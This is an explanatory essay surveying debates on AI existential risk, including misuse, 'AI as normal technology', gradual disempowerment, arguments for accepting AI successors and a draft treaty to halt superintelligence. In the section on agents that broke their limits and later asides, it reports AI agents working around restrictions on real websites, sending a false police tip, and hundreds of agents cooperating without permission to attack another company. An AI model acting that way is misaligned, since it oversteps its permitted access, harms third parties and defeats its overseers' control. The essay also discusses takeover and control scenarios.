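A superintelligence that did exactly what people told it to could also be dangerous, depending on who gave the orders. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo set out to bring about an apocalypse. Police found that the cult had enough sarin nerve gas to kill more than four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked. Companies can train their models to refuse such orders, but armies and idealists will want models without those limits, and others can strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.

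Nielsen's best counterargument is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and would have AI to help them. This has worked thousands of times. But it depends on defence keeping up with attack, and some weapons are far easier to use than to stop. Nielsen concludes that research on controlling AI could even increase the danger, by making powerful systems easier to sell. That seems too strong, since people who lose control of a system can't defend themselves with it. Still, the argument shows that being able to control superintelligence wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

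### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as a rival species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Where mistakes could do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's AI tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases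 when hospitals used it. Although 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful concept. In their view, power is what matters, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have always gained it by using tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI. They expect AI to outdo such people easily in only a few real-world tasks, and predict that it won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

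In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but think people can stop it from gaining power as it does. Engineers already limit what a program can access, monitor what it does and build systems that fail safely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI that took its orders too literally would show this in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their analysis leaves out military AI and doesn't try to describe what might happen after the next few decades.

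The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users, rather than the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but 76 percent of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without asking their employers. The most important users are the AI companies, which can use each new model to help build the next without waiting for a regulator or a redesigned factory.

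In its reply, the group mocks the objection to "superintelligence" by applying it to size. Size can mean height, weight or volume, yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The group also sees no reason why the limit of what is possible should be close to what people can do. It thinks ordinary computer security controls work well against ordinary criminals but poorly against a hostile intelligence agency, which a superintelligence would more closely resemble. It compares people who dismiss speculative risks with those who, in early 2020, thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for.

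Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the two sides were talking past each other. They said they had never claimed that human biology sets the limit, since people become more capable as their tools improve. They also argued that self-improving AI would not become all-powerful, because many of the limits on it are in the outside world and can't be removed by a better design.

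### Both accounts in late 2026

Ordinary workplaces still look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

Events inside the AI companies have gone more as the AI Futures Project predicted. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had thought the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself.

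AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the fictional AI Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. No takeover followed, but that is only mildly reassuring, because Sable also needed to deceive people and run laboratories, and a proof tests neither ability. Kraus had called the story implausible because nobody in it notices the danger until too late. In the real world, newspapers, legislators and AI companies' own employees are all discussing the danger.

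Narayanan and Kapoor say that no breakthrough should make people doubt their view, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. This is fair as a claim about the economy but less fair as one about safety, because a system that can do the work of AI researchers could be dangerous inside one company before any factory has bought it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes the related point that gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

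### The agents that broke their limits

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The July incident at OpenAI was more alarming because hundreds of agents acted together and attacked another company.

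These incidents support MIRI's prediction that systems built to finish tasks will treat restrictions as obstacles. They also count against the claim in AI as Normal Technology that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard, since two of the companies with the most expertise failed to do it.

But a system can break a rule to finish a job without having a hidden long-term plan, and nothing in Anthropic's account requires one. Both companies could still shut their agents down. Anthropic also responded with the kind of correction that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, in which people find a fault and remove the access that made it possible. The delay in Philadelphia is a reason to doubt that people would always find such faults in time.

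### How likely do experts think it is?

The most worried experts give very high estimates. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon, and Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying because of AI, according to Kraus. Geoffrey Hinton has called 10 percent within 20 years a reasonable figure for governments to use, but said in April 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 percent. In August 2023 Jan Leike, who was then leading OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, put the risk between 10 and 90 percent.

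Surveys find lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought AI experts together with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute later had two small groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, spend weeks trying to understand why they disagreed.

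| Who was asked | When | Median estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 3% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| The worried group | 2023 | 20% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
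| The sceptical group | 2023 | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |

The figures in the table aren't directly comparable with MIRI's. They account for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence or that governments act in time, and all of them are at least three years old. The superforecasters' record is also a weaker guide here than on elections. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the experts had put it at 8.6 percent.

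Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to give a probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate one from. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war have the same weakness, yet people still have to plan for nuclear war. Nielsen compares the dispute to the early twentieth century, when leading scientists disagreed about whether carbon dioxide could warm the planet because each trusted a different crude model. Scientists eventually settled that question with better models, but nobody has an equivalent model for superintelligence.

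The disagreement matters because, if only people now alive count, the five-year halt in the earlier example could be worthwhile at a risk of 20 percent but not at 3 percent. But none of the groups put the risk at zero, and the third premise is only that the danger is real.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any AI rebelling or anyone misusing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of laws and elections, but also because they depend on people. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

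A firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut competitors that don't, so they must do the same or close. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and selling chips and electricity to AI-run firms becomes more profitable than selling food and furniture to households. Shareholders might stay rich for a while, but they would no longer understand the investments AI managed for them.

Culture changes in a similar way. Until recently, people had to make and pass on every song, news story and political argument, and beliefs that ruined their believers usually had difficulty spreading. AI systems now write much of what people read and serve as companions to many. As AI systems do more of this, ideas could spread because they suit those systems, whether or not they benefit people.

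Rulers have often had to bargain with their subjects because they needed them to pay taxes and serve in the army. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. If it also had AI officials and police, it could keep working through a general strike. Governments are still a long way from this. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, but using AI for tasks like drafting letters doesn't give it control of the government.

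People normally use the economy, culture or government to correct problems in the other two, as when voters make their government regulate an industry. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that all three would decline together. Rich AI companies could buy political influence while AI-produced media persuaded the public that all was well. In the end, people might be unable to secure even food and shelter.

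In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may increase inequality and weaken democracy, but they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They expect more and more people to work at supervising AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. That gives a company good reason to make its AI obey the company, but not to keep employing people or to want what the public wants.

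A better objection is that people who still have votes and property would see what was happening and stop it. They might, but the first country to stop would fall behind the others, and people would have to agree to act while AI was still making most of them better off.

Barrett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not cover slow disempowerment, so someone can reject the argument and still worry about slow disempowerment. It could also begin with systems well short of superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone might not prevent it.

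### Applying the four tests

Gradual disempowerment easily passes the first test, because little changes at once. A hospital buys a diagnostic system, or a ministry automates its benefits office, and each decision looks like an ordinary reform.

People can also reverse the early steps, but later ones are harder to undo because skills disappear when nobody uses them. A country that had closed its medical schools would need a decade or more to replace its AI doctors with human ones. Nielsen doubts that people could easily switch off even Facebook if it proved harmful on balance, because so many powerful interests depend on it.

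Elections and courts would continue, as the Senate went on meeting under Augustus, but they would eventually lose the ability to correct mistakes. By then, voters would be choosing a government that no longer needed them, based on information AI had selected, and a new minister would have no human officials able to carry out a different policy.

Outsiders would remain only if some countries kept people in charge, and competition makes that difficult. Such a country might become too poor or too weak to help others, or even to protect itself.

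A sudden takeover by a superintelligence would fail all four tests at once, whereas gradual disempowerment would fail the last three so slowly that no single decision would seem fatal. One way to assess these decisions together would be to check regularly whether a country could still run its hospitals, courts and power grid without AI.

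## The argument that AI is one more great social change

Every generation has eventually left the world to people with different priorities. The economist Robin Hanson thinks losing power to AI would be the same kind of change, only sooner, and that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, adds that great changes have always destroyed what people took to be the whole world. If they are right, AI is another such change, and these reasons for halting it would also have been reasons to halt farming.

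### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson, a former AI researcher who teaches at George Mason University, set out his argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. It runs as follows:

1. Culture shapes people so strongly that human groups have held very different values.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
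3. Within about a century, that pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold.
4. People's descendants will therefore soon have very different values, even without AI.
5. If this happens fast enough, those descendants will live alongside people who disapprove of them, and will be more powerful.

Hanson thinks this could happen very fast. Lantz paraphrases him in *Tales from the Drift Wars* as saying that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, whereas a few centuries ago doubling took about 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it took a quarter of a million. If growth became fifty times faster, the economy would double in less than four months. Someone who lived at that pace for 40 years would see as much cultural change as 2,000 years would bring at today's pace.

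Hanson names three main differences between this future and the AI takeover that Yudkowsky fears. In a takeover, the descendants are machines, the change comes faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it has overtaken. In the slower version, older people might retire and live off their investments, though Hanson admits this is far from certain. He concludes that most people fear change itself, and would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had seen them coming. One reader replied that Hanson gives too little weight to another difference, that all humans die in the takeover.

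The third step is also hard to separate from AI. People who expect growth to become fifty times faster usually expect it because they think machines will replace human workers. Without AI or something like it, culture would probably keep changing slowly enough that most people would die of old age before their descendants became strangers to them. Hanson makes a good case that human values would drift even without AI, but not that the drift would put living people at the mercy of their descendants.

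### Would the ancient Greeks approve?

Some of Hanson's critics doubt that values have changed as much as he says. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace suggested that core values such as enjoying life have lasted while others came and went. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now. He also asked where she would draw the line, and could find no principle for deciding. Someone might not mind people forgetting a favourite song if they still liked hip hop, giving up hip hop if they still had music, or even giving up music for some other difficult and expressive art.

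The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek, once over the shock, would see a lot of good in the modern world. Hanson replied that the Greek would dislike how people no longer worship the old gods, honour their family line or defer to their elders, and how they put romance ahead of family duty.

People today are glad that the Greeks didn't fix the values of the future, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that this proves little, because almost any creature, even one that loved suffering, would be glad of the process that gave it its values. He thinks it makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood everything that had happened since. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If someone could have persuaded him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own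 standards.

If Aristotle would have changed his mind, moral change came partly from learning. This is a problem for Hanson, because such change is no precedent for a future that people would hate even after understanding it. Hanson thinks that argument and reflection have had little to do with moral change. But if so, people today should expect to be horrified by their descendants, however carefully they think about it, and Carlsmith points out that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to control it more. Carlsmith is uneasy about this, since controlling what later generations value could easily become tyrannical, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

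In his notes, the researcher Ben Garfinkel agrees with Hanson that no generation has really chosen its future. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease would follow. But every society so far has consisted of humans, whose biology strongly favours some values over others, and AI systems need not share those biases. Garfinkel therefore thinks that AI could turn out much worse by today's standards than farming did by the standards of foragers. He also distinguishes control over the distant future from control over one's own life. The people trapped in the simulation in *The Matrix* may have no less influence on the distant future than foragers had 20,000 years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives.

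### If every great change was new

Advocates of a halt often answer Hanson by listing ways AI is unprecedented. In a 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he replies that nearly every great change was unprecedented in some respect. The people who resisted each change, he says, had usually welcomed earlier ones and could describe how the new one might lead to disaster. He accepts that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses, but he wants concrete reasons to think AI is worse than the others, partly because he thinks places that blocked new technologies usually suffered for it.

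Hanson then goes through the differences people cite between AI and earlier social changes. AI has no DNA, and it may be smarter than people, lie, change the world faster, affect more of society and take people's jobs. He would deal with lost jobs through insurance and discourage the worst outcomes through legal liability. He doesn't see why the remaining differences should set AI apart from earlier changes. He rejects outright the claims that AI systems are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent and that nobody can forecast what they will do.

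Hanson is right that novelty is a poor reason for a ban. Railways carried people faster than anyone had ever travelled, and that was no reason to forbid them. But the argument for a halt is that a failure could kill everyone, and a familiar technology with that risk would need the same caution.

On that point Hanson says only that AI systems killing their human ancestors is "hardly something to expect". When a reader objected that species often wipe out others, someone replied in the Overcoming Bias comments that expecting an event means thinking it more than 50 percent likely. That usage is reasonable, but it makes Hanson's statement much less reassuring. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and in some versions of Jones's model a 5 percent risk of extinction would be too high to accept for faster growth.

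Hanson's other work gives a reason to treat a worldwide change differently. He has argued for several years that modern culture is going badly wrong. According to a summary quoted on Overcoming Bias, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture. Cultures hardly ever die now, so little stops bad habits from spreading. In the past, a culture that made a disastrous choice might disappear while its neighbours carried on. If earlier changes were corrected this way, a change that reaches everyone at once lacks that protection.

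The charge of fearing the future also does not fit everyone who worries about AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to be a technology journalist because technology fascinated him, and in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) he says he came to worry about AI reluctantly. Some people surely do fear AI because it is strange, but neither their motives nor Clark's enthusiasm for technology can settle whether AI is dangerous.

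### What past false alarms show

People have often warned of disasters that didn't happen, and some conclude that warnings about AI are wrong too. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI with old fears about coffee, according to algon33 in *the doomers were right*. The blogger Scott Alexander has heard versions of this argument so often that he devoted a post on Astral Codex Ten to working out why anyone believes it. He compares it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

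Scott Alexander argues that past panics show new warnings are probably wrong only if false alarms outnumber the real dangers that people ignored. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, and both did enormous harm. Nobody has made a fair count, and he doubts that anyone could. He admits that his own side uses the same kind of argument when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

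An old complaint can be useful evidence about a new one if the two closely match. A reader gave the example of Plato's complaints about the young. If people can't tell his description from a modern one, young people probably haven't been getting steadily worse since his time. Past fears about coffee houses don't provide similar evidence about AI, because people feared that coffee houses would lead to sedition, not human extinction.

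They were also partly right, since coffee houses did become meeting places for revolutionaries. *the doomers were right* lists other warnings that came true, including that machines would put textile workers out of work, that easier divorce would lead to more divorces, and that writing would weaken people's memories. It judges most of these changes worth it, but notes that the people who gave the warnings might not agree. This supports Hanson's view that people dislike the futures they get. It also means that "they were wrong before" is often false. The record mainly shows that later generations got used to the losses, which they could do because humanity had survived.

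Repeated warnings about the same danger should be judged differently. In a piece read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient that an experimental drug might be unsafe. The patient takes 100 mg without harm, then 250, then 500, and each time laughs at the doctor for being wrong. The patient then takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would be fatal, so the earlier warnings weren't failed predictions.

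Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that people could use this reasoning to defend a mistaken fear forever. Harmless doses should count as some evidence against the fear, and one reader proposed a puzzle that shows how much. An assistant tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she leaves all of 100 boxes empty, and if it lands tails, she hides a ball in one of them at random. Someone else then opens the boxes one at a time. After *k* empty boxes, the chance that one of the remaining boxes holds a ball is (100 − *k*)/(200 − *k*), and the chance that the next box holds it is 1/(200 − *k*).

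| Empty boxes so far | Chance that any remaining box holds the ball | Chance that the next box holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 9% | 0.91% |

Suppose there may be a ball in one of several boxes, each equally likely to contain it, and the boxes are opened one at a time. Each empty box makes it less likely that there is a ball at all, but slightly more likely that the next box contains it. If AI systems were like the boxes, each harmless release should make people slightly less convinced that the danger exists, but no less worried about the next release. Harmless releases are probably less reassuring than empty boxes, because the danger should be concentrated among the most capable systems, which nobody has built yet.

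The record of survival is even weaker as evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record one. Another reader suggested imagining a billion worlds, some of them facing a threat that kills everyone. If people in every world ignored unprecedented dangers, all the threatened worlds would be lost. History can still help because smaller disasters leave witnesses. For instance, a society that had taken seriously the harm coal smoke does to lungs might have given up coal before climate change became a serious problem. The evidence worth studying about AI is therefore how systems have misbehaved and how well people have coped so far, including in 2026.

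Judging change by its results has a further problem. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that when opponents of a change are right, they often win, and the change never takes place. So the changes people remember as successes come from a group that already excludes many of the bad ones.

### Would AI systems inherit human values?

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (Overcoming Bias, 2026), Hanson claims that AI systems are literally humanity's descendants. In the general theory of evolution, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it. By that definition, a novel is a descendant of its author, and a pebble is, to a slight degree, a descendant of the pebble that knocked it along. Living things tend to be wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones, and Hanson thinks people should extend that indulgence to AI.

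Readers replied that people love their children for reasons that don't extend to anything else the word might cover. H. L. A. Hart complained that Patrick Devlin relied on a definition for what he needed to show with evidence, and the same complaint applies here. Hanson also says that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of one's features, need one's support, are likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to one's other descendants. That last standard counts against indulging an AI that kills people, because it would be killing our other descendants.

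Much depends, then, on what AI systems would be like. Hanson expects them to resemble people because they learn from human writing and because customers want products that behave as if they had human values. Like Barnett, he compares this to raising children, who act as though they had the right values until they really do. When he told Grace that ChatGPT already cares whether *Star Trek* is better than *Star Wars*, she said that it could briefly pretend to care.

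Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AI will have human values because companies train it to fit into human jobs. Hanson also relies on laws and social pressure to keep AI systems from killing or robbing people, as they mostly keep humans from doing. Carlsmith asks whether these would still work once AI systems held most of the power. If AI systems controlled the police, laws would deter them much less.

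*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about unpredictable goals were right, it would also condemn any human descendants who had changed enough, and people would have to prevent all great change. The objection works against the claim that training reveals nothing about what an AI will later want, but less well against the more modest claim that training predicts this less reliably than upbringing does for humans, who start out with similar brains and bodies.

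One reader of that essay quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI to dogs. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people decided which dogs could breed and bred most of them to be friendly. Companies likewise choose which AI systems to develop and sell, and users don't want hostile ones. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI is domesticated now, but a system that had copied itself beyond its owner's reach would be feral, and having been selected for friendliness would be no assurance of what it would do next.

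A different objection, from a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, is that takeover stories assume AI systems will unite against people. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but they have never tried, because they don't think of themselves as a side. AI systems might be just as divided. This is a good reason to doubt that every AI would join a takeover, though hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated without anyone's permission in July's attack on Hugging Face. A war among AI systems with different aims could also kill the people caught in the middle.

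### Barnett on worlds that ended before

Barnett accepts that human extinction would be new, but he argues that the world has ended before. To a tribe of foragers 12,000 years ago, the tribe was the world, and farming brought wars, slavery and the complete destruction of many such peoples. From their point of view, everything that mattered came to an end. Barnett considers that view too narrow, because other people went on living and eventually built a much richer civilisation. He expects people one day to find it just as narrow to treat *Homo sapiens* as the whole world, since he thinks most of the friendships, discoveries and joys of the future will belong to digital people. He would accept the loss of the familiar world in return for that progress, as he is glad his ancestors did.

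Foragers suffered two very different kinds of loss. Some took up farming, and their way of life disappeared while their families survived. Even a lost culture can partly return if there are people to revive it. Cornish, for example, died out as an everyday language around 1800, and enthusiasts later relearned it from written records. Farmers killed other foragers, and this is the loss that resembles an AI takeover. Hardly anyone now thinks the killing was justified because the killers' descendants did well.

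Barnett also compares the replacement of humans by AI with the way each generation dies and another takes its place. But parents don't usually die because their children kill them, and most are glad to think their children will outlive them. A violent takeover would kill the children too. Barnett agrees that this would be a moral disaster for everyone alive at the time, and he predicts that people and AI systems will live together in peace. His comparison with the foragers therefore shows at most that something of value might remain if the worst happened, not that the danger is acceptable.

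### Extinction with and without successors

How much would remain after human extinction depends on what replaced us. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but Barnett points out that AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build their own. A strict utilitarian, who counts wellbeing equally wherever it occurs, can't assume that such a civilisation would be worth less than a human one. Barnett suspects that many people who claim to reason this way are actually guided by attachment to the human species. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in their arguments and seeing how they sound.

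This seriously weakens the argument for a halt that relies on the vast number of future lives extinction would prevent, but it weakens arguments that don't depend on those lives much less. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts people by which they object to. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, such as Parfit's, the absence of people afterwards is also bad.

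Torres, who largely holds the equivalence view and is sceptical of predictions that AI will kill everyone, imagines an AI that persuades everybody to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. People who hold the equivalence view would have no objection if nobody suffered or died early, but those who hold the further-loss view would consider it a tragedy. The latter also disagree about whether successors would count as human. Some philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to include intelligent machines that descend from people, so two people can both say they want to prevent human extinction and mean quite different things.

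| How humans disappear | Only suffering and early death matter | Future wellbeing matters too, whoever has it | The human future matters in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose to have no children, and nothing replaces them | Not bad | Very bad | Very bad |
| They choose to have no children, and happy AI systems replace them | Not bad | Perhaps not bad | Bad |
| Happy AI systems kill them | Very bad | Bad for the victims, but much of the future's value survives | Very bad |
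| AI systems that feel nothing kill them | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad |

On all three views, killing people is wrong, even if happy successors do it. Most philosophers who believe that the world would be better without people also oppose killing them, because they want humanity to end by choice. The ordinary belief that it is wrong to kill 8 billion people is therefore enough reason to oppose a violent takeover, without any special loyalty to the species.

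The difference between the last two rows depends on whether AI systems can feel anything, and nobody knows whether they can. Hanson says in *AI is Acceleration* (Overcoming Bias, 2026) that people have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. When a reader told Barnett that he was assuming AI lives would be as valuable as human ones, he answered that they might be worth more or less, and that people should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement is a reason to wait, because people know that human lives can be worth living, and researchers may learn more about AI minds. If people let AI replace them and the machines turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to regret it.

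### What evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Hanson and Carlsmith disagree about how closely AI systems would resemble people and whether laws would restrain those systems, and better research on AI could narrow their disagreement. How far human values would drift without AI is also a factual question, though it would take centuries to answer. Whether AI systems have feelings is a factual question too, but no experiment proposed so far would clearly resolve it.

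Other disagreements would remain no matter how much evidence there was. Suppose everyone knew that AI systems would be happy, harm nobody and gradually replace humans as people chose to have fewer children. Barnett would probably welcome this, but someone who wants humans to exist in a thousand years would not. Neither would be wrong about the facts, so scientific consensus couldn't settle their disagreement, though the 2025 Statement's other condition, public buy-in, might.

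Barnett's opposition to a pause depends less on his view of successors than it might seem. He thinks delay would be rational for people alive today if extinction were very likely (for example, above 50 percent). He would rather speed up if the risk were below about 15 percent, because AI could cure diseases that will otherwise kill many people alive today. But the right threshold also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. In the earlier example, a five-year halt would be justified if it cut the risk from 15 percent to below about 10.6 percent, even for someone who cared only about people now alive.

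## Whether a halt would itself endanger society

The only harm from the five-year halt in the earlier example was delay. A real halt would also need inspectors, new laws and a way to deal with governments that refused to stop. Premise 4 of the case for a halt is that such measures would not destroy a society's means of correction, or are less likely to do so than superintelligence is. Some critics believe the reverse, because they expect that any ban strict enough to work would require a world police force, and they fear that people might never be able to get rid of it.

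### What a worldwide halt would require

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty for a global ban and comment on its fifteen articles. They don't expect governments to sign it soon, but they want a text ready in case leaders become alarmed enough to negotiate. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed.

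The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. It would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

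Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still sell access to existing models, while inspectors used cameras and power readings to check that nobody was training new ones. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to train a model large enough to be banned, so the rules would affect almost no hobbyists. New chips would be fairly easy to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones.

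Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that training needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100 times the legal maximum today could be trained within the limit in a little over four years. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden work. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and put auditors in some organisations. By the draft's rough estimate, the leading AI companies employ 5,000 technical staff.

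A government that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection, and if the Council approved, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb it, even in a country that had never signed. The treaty would have no end date, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters. The restrictions would end once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of AI control, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

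Part of the plan is already out of date. It assumes that the AI systems of August 2025 could do little to speed up AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. It warns that if AI became able to automate much of its own development, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models, which would be more invasive. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026 suggests that this is starting to happen. A halt agreed now would therefore need more surveillance than the plan describes.

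### The four tests applied to a halt

The draft treaty would greatly change one industry and one field of research, but it would change most people's daily lives very little. Hospitals and schools would carry on using the AI they already have. But the whole world would have to adopt the rules within months, so nobody could try them in one country first. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with shared information about data centres. This approach is closer to the piecemeal reform that Popper recommended.

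Engineers could restart the computers in days, but lifting the halt might be politically hard. Either the United States or China could keep it in force after the other decided it was no longer needed. Other countries would have little say, because amendments would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed.

Elections, courts and newspapers would continue under a halt, and people who thought it was a mistake could campaign against it. They would have a harder time proving their case, though, because the treaty would forbid some of the research that might show the fear of extinction was unfounded.

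A halt's greatest weakness is that it would leave no outsiders, since it works only if it covers every country. Countries would still have their own governments, but none could continue developing AI and show the others what they were missing.

On this evidence, a halt is a reform, though an unusually large one. If it proved unnecessary, people would be poorer and sicker than they could have been, but they could still notice the mistake and repeal the halt. It would threaten a whole society only if enforcing it led to tyranny or a major war.

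### Would it take a police state?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at a New York Times conference in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules but gave up on them after AI companies blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

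Matthew Barnett made a detailed case for this in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, and algorithms have improved even faster. Barnett thought it might eventually be possible to train human-level AI with 10²⁴ operations, which then cost about a million dollars. The treaty that MIRI later drafted sets its legal maximum at the same number. Barnett pointed out that governments can't even get rid of tax havens, and that a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. He concluded that a ban lasting many decades would probably need a worldwide police state to watch ordinary computers and stop researchers from sharing ideas. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who also opposes a pause, feared that the global government it would require would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she also regards as an existential catastrophe.

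Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence showed that one was. One of his readers doubted that the choice would ever arise, because governments and voters would give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If that reader is right, the halt would fail to stop superintelligence rather than lead to totalitarian rule, so the objection belongs to premise 5.

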